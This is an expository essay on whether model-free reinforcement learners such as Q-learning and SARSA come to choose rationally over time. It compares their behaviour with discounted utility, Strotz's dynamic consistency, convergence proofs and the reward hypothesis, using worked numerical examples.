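# Can model-free reinforcement learning produce rational choice over time?

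## The question and the ideas it needs

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act well when guided only by reward, a number it receives after each action. The simplest learners are model-free. They estimate how much reward each action leads to and correct the estimates by trial and error, without working out what their actions cause. Engineers use model-free learning to build software, and psychologists and neuroscientists use it to model animals and people. Decision theory developed separately, in economics and philosophy, as an account of how a rational agent ought to choose. It is an open question whether a model-free learner ends up choosing rationally by the standards of decision theory when the consequences of a choice arrive over time.

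*Is a bird in the hand worth two in the future?* (Kalenscher and Pennartz, 2008), a review of research on choices over time, describes an animal that can have four items of food after three seconds or ten items after six. The large option yields about 1.7 items per second and the small one about 1.3, so someone who knew these figures could work out that waiting is better. If the long wait rose to nine seconds, the large option would yield about 1.1 items per second, and the animal should take the small one. But a model-free learner does not know the figures. It has only the rewards that came after its past actions, and for most of the long wait no reward comes. Can it learn to choose the larger reward, and by what measure would that be the right choice?

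### Utility under risk and over time

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the orthodox theory of choice under risk, which is that one should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Utility measures what an outcome is worth to the agent, which need not be proportional to the outcome's size. Suppose an agent can have four items of food for certain or toss a coin for ten or nothing. The toss averages five items, so an agent that values every item equally should toss. If utility instead grows with the square root of the number of items, the certain four are worth 2 and the toss about 1.6, so the agent should decline the toss. Neither agent makes a mistake, because they have different utilities.

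John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that such utilities can be derived from an agent's preferences between gambles if those preferences meet four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness). It must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A (transitivity). It must find some gamble between the best and the worst outcome exactly as good as a middling one (continuity). Mixing the same third gamble into two others must not change its preference between them (independence). If these conditions hold, outcomes can be assigned numbers so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities to be objective chances, while the statistician Leonard Savage later took them to be the agent's own degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational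 Choice* points out that the formalism allows either interpretation.

Discounted utility carries the idea over to time, with weights for delay in place of probabilities. In the notation of Kalenscher and Pennartz, the value at time t of a stream of consumption c is

U(t) = D(0)·u(c at t) + D(1)·u(c at t+1) + D(2)·u(c at t+2) + …

where u is the utility of what one consumes at a given moment and D is the discount function, the weight for each length of delay. The economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed the model in 1937, let D shrink by the same proportion in every period. The reinforcement learner's goal has the same form, with rewards where the utilities stood. It seeks to maximise the expected value of the return:

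G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.8, a reward of 10 is worth 8 if it comes one step later and 6.4 if two steps later. A constant γ keeps plans stable because each step forward in time multiplies the weight on every remaining reward by the same factor, 1/γ, so the ranking of the options doesn't change.

### Plans that do not last

The weights could shrink in some other way, and *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) considers what would follow. Suppose a person chooses the best possible plan of consumption and can reconsider it later, when tastes and means have turned out exactly as expected. If the weight on a future pleasure depends on how far off it is, the person will confirm the original plan at every later date only when the weight has the form kᵗ, which shrinks by a constant proportion per unit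 of delay. In Strotz's example, constant discounting gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance whether the person is choosing in 1956 or in 1957, so the division of consumption between them that looked best in 1956 still looks best a year later. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan one earlier judged best, provided no new information has arrived.

Weighting some dates more than others can make choices inconsistent over time only if the weights depend on how far away the dates are. Strotz might give extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, but that extra weight stays the same as the day approaches.

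An invented example shows how a person can make a plan and later abandon it. Suppose she weights rewards in the current year by 1, the next year by 0.5 and the year after by 0.4. In 1957, she will be able to choose between a prize worth 10 immediately and one worth 15 a year later. In 1956, she values the early prize at 5 and the late one at 6, so she plans to wait. In 1957, she values them at 10 and 7.5, so she takes the early prize, even though nothing has changed except the date.

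Now suppose that in 1956 she is also offered something worth 5.5 immediately if she gives up the later choice. A naive chooser assumes that she will follow her present plan, so she values the later choice at 6 and turns the offer down. She ends up with the early prize, which was worth only 5 to her in 1956. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will actually do and takes the 5.5. She would do better still if she could commit in 1956 to following her plan, which is worth 6.

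Strotz's paper describes both the "naive" and the "sophisticated" person, though those labels came later. The naive person, whom he calls a "spendthrift", does not notice the inconsistency. The sophisticated person notices it and either precommits or chooses the best plan among those he will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz precommitted himself by taking his salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine, which meant giving up the interest. He thought it would be irrational to stick to an old plan that no longer looks best, so he did not consider the change of mind irrational in itself. In his view, reason requires people to take the coming conflict into account when they plan.

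Dynamic consistency allows any change of plan that new information justifies, and rules out only reversals caused by the passage of time alone. Kalenscher and Pennartz also defend changes of mind, using the example of the Concorde, which kept receiving money long after its weak prospects were clear, but abandoning it would have been a response to new information and so dynamically consistent. Experimenters often look for reversals caused by time alone indirectly, by asking about two delays at once. Someone who is indifferent between $10 in 5 days and $50 in 20 days should, under constant discounting, also be indifferent between $10 in 15 days and $50 in 30. People and animals often deviate from this pattern toward hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones.

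### How a model-free learner works

The standard description of the learner's world is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state, receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. This is called the Markov property. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where the states are board positions, the actions are one player's available moves, and the reward comes at the end of the game. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

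The choice between four items and ten fits this framework if each step lasts three seconds. At the choice point, the agent can choose "small", which gives a reward of 4 and ends the trial, or "large", which gives no immediate reward and leads to a waiting state. While waiting, it can "stay", which gives a reward of 10, or "leave", which gives none. Let γ be 0.8 per step.

A Q-value is the estimated return from taking a given action in a given state and following some policy afterwards. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, define the true quantity behind the estimate as

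Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here R is the average immediate reward, P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ onwards under the policy. The sum runs over all possible next states. Under the best policy, staying is worth 10, going for the large reward is worth 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, and going for the small one is worth 4. An agent with these three numbers would need no others, since it could take the action with the highest value in any state. Value and reward can differ widely. *Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide for philosophers of mind, gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which is no pleasure in itself but has value because it leads to coffee. Likewise, "large" at the choice point has a reward of 0 but a value of 8.

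The values also depend on what happens after the food. If the long wait is extended to nine seconds, the large reward still has the higher value in a one-off choice, 6.4 compared with 4. But if the same choice repeats as soon as each trial ends, always taking the small reward has a return of 20 and always waiting has a return of only about 13, because every long wait also delays all later meals. With the original six-second wait, the returns are 20 and about 22. So at this γ, the discounted return favours the same option as items per second when the choice is repeated, but may not when it is made only once.

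The learner starts without any of these numbers. Temporal-difference learning is a way of approaching them by correcting each estimate with the help of the next one. Haas explains it through weather forecasts. Suppose a forecaster on Monday gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday gives 60 per cent. She could wait for Saturday to find out how good Monday's forecast was, but she can already lower it in the light of Tuesday's. Q-learning applies this to actions:

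Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) on the right is the old estimate, and r is the reward just received. The "max" term is the highest estimate among the actions b available in the next state, which amounts to assuming that the agent will take the best of them. The factor γ reduces this term for one step of delay. Adding r to the discounted maximum gives a new estimate of the action's value. The prediction error is the new estimate minus the old one, so it is positive when things have gone better than expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

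Suppose every estimate begins at zero, α is 0.5, and the learner goes for the large reward and stays for it several times running.

| Completed waits | Estimate for "large" at the choice point | Estimate for "stay" while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 9.4 |

When the learner first receives the ten items of food, it updates only its estimate for the action just before them. The estimate for the earlier choice that made them possible doesn't change until the next trial. Trying the small option once raises its estimate to 2 immediately. A learner that tried each option once and then always took the one with the higher estimate would therefore take the small reward for ever. To avoid this, such learners have to explore. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the learner takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one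 with small probability ε. Watkins and Dayan proved that, with enough exploration and under certain other conditions, the estimates converge to the true values.

SARSA, a method that textbooks trace to Rummery and Niranjan (1994), changes one term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

SARSA replaces the best next action in Q-learning's update with a′, the action the learner actually takes next. Its name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. The two rules differ only when the learner takes an action other than the one it rates highest. With ε at 0.1, half of the random actions in the waiting state will be "leave", so one wait in twenty ends with nothing. Q-learning's value for "large" is still 8 because its update ignores these random exits, while SARSA's is about 7.6 because it averages them in.

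The gap can change which reward the learner chooses. Suppose an impulse makes it abandon six waits in ten. "Large" is then worth only 3.2, less than the small reward. A SARSA learner will discover this and switch. A Q-learner will keep its estimate of 8 and go on choosing a reward that it usually fails to wait for. The Q-learner resembles a naive chooser because its estimate assumes it will act well later, while the SARSA learner resembles a sophisticated one because its estimate reflects what it actually does. The likeness is loose, since a SARSA learner doesn't predict its own behavior and its estimate falls only because it has often missed the food.

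Both methods are model-free, and they differ from model-based methods in what the agent stores and what it computes when it chooses. A model-free learner stores one number for each action in each state and compares those numbers when it chooses. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls these numbers "cached" values. A model-based agent stores knowledge of where actions lead and what rewards they bring, and computes values from this knowledge when it needs them. The encyclopedia's example is a choice of restaurant. Someone who knows that one place is a $2 bus ride away, costs $30 and rates 8 out of 10, and that the place next door costs $50 and rates 10, can compare the two without relying on how past visits turned out.

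Cached values take little computation to use but are slow to correct. If the large reward shrinks from 10 items to 3 after the estimates have settled, a model-based agent that learns of the change revalues "large" at 2.4 and takes the small reward on the next trial. A Q-learner with α at 0.5 must choose the large reward five more times before its estimate falls below 4, because the smaller reward first lowers the estimate for staying, which then lowers the estimate for the choice over later trials. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* reports on mixed designs that alternate between trial and error in the real world and planning with a learned model.

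### Three standards of success

A learner of this kind could count as rational by three standards, and it can meet one and miss another.

Computer scientists normally ask whether model-free reinforcement learning maximises expected discounted reward. They take the rewards, the states and γ as fixed, and the learner succeeds if it finds a policy with the highest expected return. Some think this is the only question to ask. Haas cites the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's main textbook. They hold that everything we mean by an agent's goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

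Dynamic consistency is a different requirement, and in one way a weaker one, because an agent can meet it with a bad plan. An agent that plans to take the small reward and does so on every trial is perfectly consistent, but each time it gets less than half the food it could have had. Applying the standard to a model-free learner takes some interpretation, since the learner has no explicit plan, and the closest equivalent is its value estimates. A value of 8 for "large" depends on the agent staying through the wait, so a learner that chooses the large reward because of that value and then leaves before the wait is over has done something very like breaking a plan.

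Expected utility theory requires choices between risky options to fit some utility function, combined with objective chances in von Neumann and Morgenstern's version or with the agent's own degrees of belief in Savage's. The person with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 could satisfy this requirement at every date and still abandon her plans. A reward maximiser could violate it without any inconsistency over time. If it receives one unit of reward per item of food, it will accept the coin toss for ten items over the certain four. But if food is worth less to it the more it has, as in the square-root case, that choice maximises its expected reward and not its expected utility. It is also unclear what would count as a model-free learner's beliefs in Savage's version, because the learner stores no probabilities.

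Strotz noted in a footnote that the utility scale inferred from a person's trade-offs between dates need not match the scale inferred from the same person's gambles. When he sketched how to add risk to his model, he used a separate function for each. A reinforcement learner has a single number, the reward, for both purposes.

### What counts as a state

Utility and reward also attach to different things. Utility attaches to outcomes as the agent describes them, so ten items of food on an empty stomach and ten items after a full meal can be two outcomes with different utilities. Reward, as Aronowitz observes, is just a number indexed to a time. A reward of 10 doesn't identify the action that produced it or the circumstances that made it 10. The learner makes that connection when it records the number under the state and action its own table lists for that time.

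A learner's list of states is its state representation, and the usual theory takes it as given. In software a designer often writes the list, while an animal has to form its own. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the question of what the states and actions are fundamental and often overlooked, and adds that different answers will produce extremely different behaviour from the same algorithm in the same environment. Even whether the Markov property holds depends on the list. In tic-tac-toe, the board alone may be enough to predict the opponent's next move, but if players take more risks when they are ahead in the day's games, the prediction also requires the running score.

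In the food example, "large" could reach a value of 8 only because the table had a separate row for waiting. A learner that treated the choice point and the wait as the same state would have one set of estimates for two situations that need different ones, and more practice would not fix this.

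## Proofs that trial-and-error learning finds the best policy

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning finds the best policy if the learner's table has a separate row for every state that matters. Their proof is the strongest reason to think that an agent without a model of its world could come to choose rationally over time. But the proof assumes unlimited experience, and a learner can choose badly for a long time before it finds the best policy.

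### The convergence theorem

The theorem is that a Q-learner's estimates converge, with probability 1, to the true Q-values of the best policy under these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states and actions and has the Markov property, and the learner can tell which state it is in.
- The learner keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. Watkins had already found in 1989 that estimates stored in other forms may not converge correctly.
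- Rewards are bounded, meaning that none is larger in size than some fixed number.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The learning rate shrinks at the right speed. If α₁, α₂, α₃ … are the rates on successive tries of one action in one state, their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares must be finite.

A rate of 1/n on the nth try meets the last condition, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while the sum of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, approaches about 1.64. Each estimate is then the plain average of all the samples so far. A constant rate of 0.5, as in the food example, fails the condition because the sum of its squares also grows without limit. That rate worked there because nothing in the example was random. When rewards vary from one try to the next, a learner with this rate keeps moving its estimate halfway toward the latest result,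 so the estimate never settles.

Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that requiring infinitely many tries may seem too demanding, but they argue that in a random world no method could be sure of finding the best policy with fewer. The learner's reason for trying each action doesn't matter. Its estimates would converge even if it always chose at random, although it would then never use them to choose. The theorem therefore covers only what the learner's estimates converge to, and whether it also behaves well depends on how it chooses actions.

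A learner that acts on the converged values meets two of the three standards from the previous section. Its policy has the highest expected discounted return from every state. The action it values most during a wait is therefore the same one that made waiting seem worthwhile at the choice point, so the learner is also dynamically consistent.

### Why the estimates converge

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) gave a simpler proof in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, which connects Q-learning to stochastic approximation, an older theory of how noisy estimates converge.

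For the first, suppose that the learner did know the average rewards and the transition probabilities. It could then update its whole table at once, using the rule

(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b)

This is the Bellman update, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The table of true values, Q\*, is the only one that it leaves unchanged. Any other table moves closer to Q\*:

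max |TQ − Q\*| ≤ γ max |Q − Q\*|

Here "max" means the largest error anywhere in the table. Suppose no entry is wrong by more than 10. Then the value of the best next action is wrong by at most 10, and so is any average of such values over the possible next states. Multiplying by a γ of 0.9 reduces this limit to 9, and the reward term adds no error. Each round therefore shrinks the limit by 10%, and after 22 rounds the largest error is below 1. Mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction.

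A real Q-learner can't compute T because it doesn't have the transition probabilities. The second fact is that the sample r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) equals the Bellman update plus a random error that averages zero, because each next state occurs with exactly those probabilities. This explains the condition on learning rates. The rates add up to infinity, so the estimate can move as far as it needs to from any starting point. The sum of their squares is finite, which limits the total variance the random errors can add, and the errors average out.

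Jaakkola and colleagues also relax one condition by requiring rewards to have bounded variance rather than bounded size. Both proofs extend to the undiscounted case, where γ is 1, if the process is certain to end whatever the agent does.

### Seven tries before patience

Convergence can be so slow that a learner looks impatient. Suppose one action gives a reward of 5 immediately, while another leads through two more states and gives a reward of 8 on the third step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the delayed option is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 8 = 6.48, so the best policy is to wait. Suppose also that the learning rate is 0.5, all estimates start at 0, and the learner tries both options equally often.

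| Tries of each option | Estimate for the immediate 5 | Estimate for the delayed 8 at the choice point | Estimate one step into the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 4.38 | 0.81 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 4.69 | 2.03 | 4.95 |
| 5 | 4.84 | 3.24 | 5.85 |
| 6 | 4.92 | 4.25 | 6.41 |
| 7 | 4.96 | 5.01 | 6.75 |

The learner rates the immediate 5 above the delayed option until the seventh try. An agent that knew both options would do so only if its discount factor were below about 0.79, so someone watching the learner's choices could easily conclude that it discounts the future more heavily than it does.

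Watkins and Dayan's proof shows what the low estimates represent. They imagine writing each experience on a card and adding it to a deck. To replay an action in a given state, a player searches the deck, newest card first, for cards recording that action in that state. At each matching card, the player tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state it records and continues with only the older cards. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. If the cards run out, the player receives the starting estimate.

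The Q-learner's estimates always equal the best attainable values in this card game, and the game gets closer to the real world as the deck grows. In the example, a player who sets out for the delayed reward after six tries has about a 66 per cent chance of reaching it before the cards run out. The learner therefore values the delayed reward at about 4.25, which is 66 per cent of 6.48, as if the reward failed to arrive about one time in three.

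The last column of the table shows how much the learner loses by not looking ahead. After five tries, it values the state one step into the delay at 5.85, or 5.27 after one step of discounting, which is already more than the immediate option is worth. A learner that could predict the next state could use this number and choose to wait, but the Q-learner compares only its two estimates at the choice point, which are still 4.84 for the immediate option and 3.24 for waiting.

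A learner that explores at random one time in ten picks the delayed option only about one time in twenty while its estimates favour the immediate 5, so it will need about 140 choices to try that option seven times. If it uses a learning rate of 1/n, as the theorem would allow, it must try the delayed option twenty times instead of seven, because averaging gives the early samples, taken when the later states still had estimates near 0, as much weight as the recent ones.

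### The best policy and the learner's own policy

SARSA needs an extra condition, because the learner's random actions lower its estimates for as long as it explores. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that SARSA converges to the best policy if its exploration is "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The learner must keep trying every action forever, while the probability of choosing an action other than the one with the highest estimate falls to zero. One schedule that works is to explore with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1.

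This schedule meets the condition, so the theorem still holds, but learning can take longer than any learner will live. In the example above, suppose the learner has tried the immediate option and rates it at 5, and that it uses a learning rate of 1/n. It needs to try the delayed option twenty times, but it does so only through random exploration, which becomes rarer with every visit. Even with c close to 1, the expected number of tries doesn't reach twenty until the learner has faced the choice more than 10¹⁷ times.

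Practical systems often keep exploring at a fixed rate, in which case Q-learning and SARSA can learn different policies. Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates this with a task in which a learner crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping over the edge gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. Q-learning and SARSA each take a random action one time in ten. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so its random actions occasionally take it over. SARSA learns a longer path away from the edge and earns more reward while learning.

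A random action at the edge has a one-in-four chance of leading over it. Each step along the edge therefore carries a 2.5 per cent chance of a fall, which is an expected penalty of 2.5. Walking one row further from the edge adds only two steps to the whole journey. The short path is best for a walker that never takes random actions, as both of these walkers sometimes do.

As in the food example, the Q-learner resembles a naive chooser and the SARSA learner a sophisticated one. A theorem by Singh and colleagues makes the comparison more exact. It covers learners that never stop exploring, choosing the action with the highest estimate most often and the others with fixed probabilities. If the learning rates shrink as before, SARSA converges to the best policy that this way of exploring allows. Strotz's consistent planner likewise picks the best plan among those he will actually follow.

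The best restricted policy need not resemble the best policy overall. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example, also with γ at 0.9, in which the better of two actions in one state depends on how much the learner explores. If it never explores, the first action has a value of 75.8 and the second 74.9. If it explores half the time, the second action is better, by 58.8 to 58.6, because the first leads to a state where a random choice can reduce the reward.

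The SARSA learner has to allow for random actions that its designer built in, whereas Strotz's planner has to allow for later changes in his own preferences. If exploration gradually fades, SARSA and Q-learning both end up on the short path along the cliff and the conflict disappears. Strotz's planner can't remove his conflict by practising, because it comes from how he weights the future.

Singh and colleagues note that their result for fixed exploration requires the learning rate to shrink to zero while exploration continues. The learner therefore ends up giving up reward for experiments from which it can no longer learn anything.

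### How much experience is needed

Later work has put limits on the number of samples that Q-learning requires. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, mainly study a learner with a simulator that supplies one sample of every action in every state in each round, so the learner has no exploration problem. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For all estimates to be within a tolerance δ of the true values, the number of samples must be of the order of

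(number of states × number of actions) / ((1 − γ)⁴ δ²)

ignoring logarithmic factors. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the learner looks, and is known as the effective horizon. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Making the learner that much more patient therefore multiplies the required experience by about 10,000.

Part of this increase is unavoidable. Values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so a fixed tolerance becomes stricter as γ rises. In the worst case, the number of samples any method needs grows at least with the cube of the horizon. Model-based methods achieve this minimum rate, so the same change in γ multiplies the number of samples they need by about 1,000. Li and colleagues constructed a problem with only four states and two actions in which ordinary Q-learning does need the fourth power, so a better analysis could not remove the gap between it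 and model-based methods.

They trace the extra factor to overestimation. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate will be 6 three times in four and 4 otherwise, which averages 5.5. Q-learning uses the higher estimate in its update, so it passes this error back to earlier states. With only one action, the problem disappears and temporal-difference learning reaches the third power. A modified Q-learning that reduces the noise in its samples also reaches it, so a model-free learner can avoid the extra factor.

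The learning rate can matter much more than this. For the simple rate of 1/n, the upper bound that Li and colleagues cite from earlier work contains the factor 2^(1/(1−γ)), which is about 1,000 when γ is 0.9 and about 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99. A rate that shrinks more slowly, 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n), avoids this exponential factor. All these formulas describe the worst case and leave out constants, so they don't predict how many tries a particular animal or program will need. They do show that learning to be patient can take a great many tries, even for a learner with perfect access to its world.

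The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that consumers could learn roughly optimal behavior by trial and error, even if they couldn't do the mathematics. *Individual Learning About Consumption* (Allen and Carroll, 2001) tested this idea on the problem of how much to save. Its simulated consumers receive an income of 0.7, 1 or 1.3 each period, with an average of 1. They can't borrow, their savings earn no interest, and they discount future utility by a factor of 0.95 per period.

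The exact solution is a curve with no simple formula, but a straight line does almost as well. Under this linear rule, the consumer aims for a target level of wealth, spending more than average income when above it and less when below it. A person who knew the exact solution would give up only 0.3 per cent of one period's average income to avoid switching permanently to the best linear rule, but 57 per cent to avoid switching to a rule of spending everything. So the consumers have only two numbers to learn, the target and how quickly to return to it.

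Allen and Carroll gave each consumer 400 rules to try, each a different combination of these numbers. The consumer followed each rule for a set number of periods, added up the discounted utility, repeated this from the same starting wealth, and then picked the rule with the highest average. A rule counted as good if its loss compared with the exact solution was less than 0.05, and 20 of the 400 rules met this standard. The results below are for 1,000 consumers who began without savings.

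| Periods per trial | Trials per rule | Total periods lived | Consumers who found a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4,000 | 7% |
| 50 | 1 | 20,000 | 24% |
| 50 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 68% |
| 50 | 200 | 4,000,000 | 86% |

After 4,000 periods of experience, the results were barely better than a random pick, which would succeed 5 per cent of the time. Allen and Carroll, who treated each period as a year, estimated that even a very efficient search that had to compare only four rules would take 10,000 periods. Saving is hard to learn about because the effects of spending a little more today are spread over many later years, and random changes in income hide them.

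These figures don't apply directly to Q-learning. Allen and Carroll's consumers judge each rule as a whole and learn nothing about one rule while following another. A Q-learner updates an estimate after every step and can learn about the best policy while following a different one, so it might well need less experience. But it would face the same delays and noise. The simulated consumers also had an advantage over real people because they could start every trial with the same wealth.

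Allen and Carroll suggested that people might learn from one another instead, because a million consumers together gather a million periods of experience in one period. *Learning the Optimal Buffer-Stock Consumption Rule of Carroll* (2013) reports simulations of this idea, in which neither individual trial and error nor imitation produced satisfactory saving. Consumers did better when they formed expectations from a mental model that they revised as they went along, but they were then no longer purely model-free.

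### Outside Markov environments

The theorems for Q-learning and SARSA apply to a learner that keeps returning to the same Markov states. In the most general environments, the next observation and reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. No complete history ever occurs twice, so a table of past results for each history is no use. Theorists had found agents that learn to act optimally in these environments, but all of them were model-based. The best known is AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It weighs up many possible environments and plans the best action given all of them, but it is a theoretical ideal that no computer could run.

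*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, the first model-free agent with a proof of this kind. For each available action, AIQI uses the whole history to predict its own discounted reward over a fixed number of future steps, rather than predicting what it will observe. It then takes the action with the highest average prediction, except for a small share of the time, when it chooses at random. The predictions come from a weighted mixture of hypotheses about this reward, and hypotheses that predict well gain weight by Bayes' rule.

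The agent can't know the return from an action until all those steps have passed, so Kim and Lee give it several predictors that take turns. Each predictor records a return only at widely spaced moments, when the previous return is complete.

They prove that for any tolerance, however small, some settings will, with probability 1, eventually keep the agent's expected return within that tolerance of the best possible. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.1, exploring one time in a thousand and predicting 66 steps ahead is enough.

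The agent's predictions come to match what its own behavior yields. It then nearly always takes the action that is best given how it will behave later, so changing any single action would gain it little. If this stays true for many steps in a row, changing the whole plan would also gain it little, because discounting makes rewards after those steps almost worthless.

The main condition is that one of the agent's hypotheses about its returns must be exactly right. This is hard to meet because the returns depend on the agent's choices, which in turn depend on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee meet it with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult the device. They also experimented with a version that a computer can run, but the proof is for the ideal agent and sets no limit on how long it takes to learn. AIQI is also very different from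 a table with one number per action, because it remembers its entire history and assigns probabilities to hypotheses.

Like SARSA, AIQI learns the value of the policy that produced its experience. If another agent's choices produced that experience, AIQI may learn which actions earn the most reward when followed by the other agent's behavior, and these may not be the best actions for AIQI itself. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can then fail even when some policy would succeed. AIXI doesn't have this weakness, because it learns about the environment and works out what a different policy would achieve.

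## When maximising reward is maximising expected utility

The convergence theorems concern expected discounted reward. A learner that maximises expected discounted reward also maximises expected utility if the utility of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards, but expected utility theory doesn't require utility to take that form. If the prizes in a gamble are whole histories, the worth of one event can depend on everything that happened before it. A learner's rewards can reflect this only if its states record enough of the past.

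### Utility that depends on total winnings

Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total payoff. A coin toss first gives it 0 or 9, and then it chooses between a sure 3 and an even chance of 0 or 7.

| Won on the toss | Utility of taking the 3 | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √3 = 1.73 | ½√0 + ½√7 = 1.32 |
| 9 | √12 = 3.46 | ½√9 + ½√16 = 3.50 |

The agent should take the 3 if it has won nothing and gamble if it has won 9. The gamble pays 3.5 on average, and the square root is closer to a straight line at higher totals, so an agent that already has 9 has less reason to avoid the risk. The agent could make this plan before the toss and carry it out afterwards, so it is dynamically consistent.

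A model-free learner whose state omits past winnings can't follow the plan. It has only one estimate for each option, so it prefers the same option however the coin landed and gets one of the two cases wrong. Adding the winnings to the state is not enough if the learner's rewards are the payoffs themselves. It will then gamble in both cases, because the gamble's expected payoff is 3.5 and the alternative's is 3.

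The rewards also have to change. If each reward is the change in utility, winning 9 gives a reward of √9 − √0 = 3, and winning 3 more gives √12 − √9 = 0.46. With γ at 1, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. After a win of 9, the learner's estimates will approach 0.46 for the sure 3 and 0.50 for the gamble, so it will gamble. After a win of 0, they will approach 1.73 for the sure 3 and 1.32 for the gamble, so it will take the 3.

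| Reward | Are winnings part of the state? | What the learner does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | No | Always gambles | 2.41 |
| Payoff | Yes | Always gambles | 2.41 |
| Change in utility | No | Always takes the 3 | 2.60 |
| Change in utility | Yes | Takes the 3 after 0, gambles after 9 | 2.62 |

Most of the gain here comes from the new reward, because an agent with 9 is almost indifferent between the two options. But the larger state requires a separate table row for every total the learner might reach, and the learner has to estimate the values in each row from experience. If the task never ends and the total keeps growing, the learner never returns to the same state, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning no longer applies.

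### When preferences fit a sum of rewards

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis holds, meaning that an agent's goals amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards. If the reward for a step may depend on the whole history, it is enough for the agent's preferences to meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, because each reward can be set to the change in utility at that step. But an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. If rewards must be Markov, depending only on the latest step, the agent's preferences must also meet a fifth condition.

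The condition compares two continuations, A and B, with and without the same step e in front of them. Bowling and colleagues state it purely as a preference between gambles, but it is easier to read in terms of utility:

u(e, then A) − u(e, then B) = γ(e) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here γ(e) is a number between 0 and 1. It may differ from one step to another, but it must be the same for all continuations. An earlier step may therefore shrink the difference between two continuations but never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues call this temporal γ-indifference, and they prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward r gives

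u(e, then h) = r(e) + γ(e) u(h)

for every history h. This is the familiar return, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step.

Square-root utility fails the fifth condition. The sure 3 is better than the gamble by 0.41 without the win of 9 but worse by 0.04 with it, and no factor between 0 and 1 turns 0.41 into −0.04.

Some risk-averse utility functions do pass. One example is 1 − exp(−0.1 × total payoff). For an agent with nothing, the sure 3 gives an expected utility of 0.259 and the gamble gives 0.252. For an agent with 9, the figures are 0.699 and 0.696. The agent takes the 3 either way, so it doesn't need to remember what it has won. Winning 9 has the same effect as receiving a reward of 0.593 and then discounting later rewards by a factor of 0.407.

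Among continuous utilities that rise with the total, only straight lines and exponentials have this property. If earlier winnings w are never to affect later choices, u(w + x) must rank all gambles over x just as u(x) does. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their scale and zero point, so

u(w + x) = a(w) + b(w) u(x)

must hold for every w, where a(w) and b(w) are numbers that depend only on w. No other continuous increasing function satisfies this equation. Anyone whose aversion to risk fades as they get richer, as with the square root, needs to keep track of their wealth.

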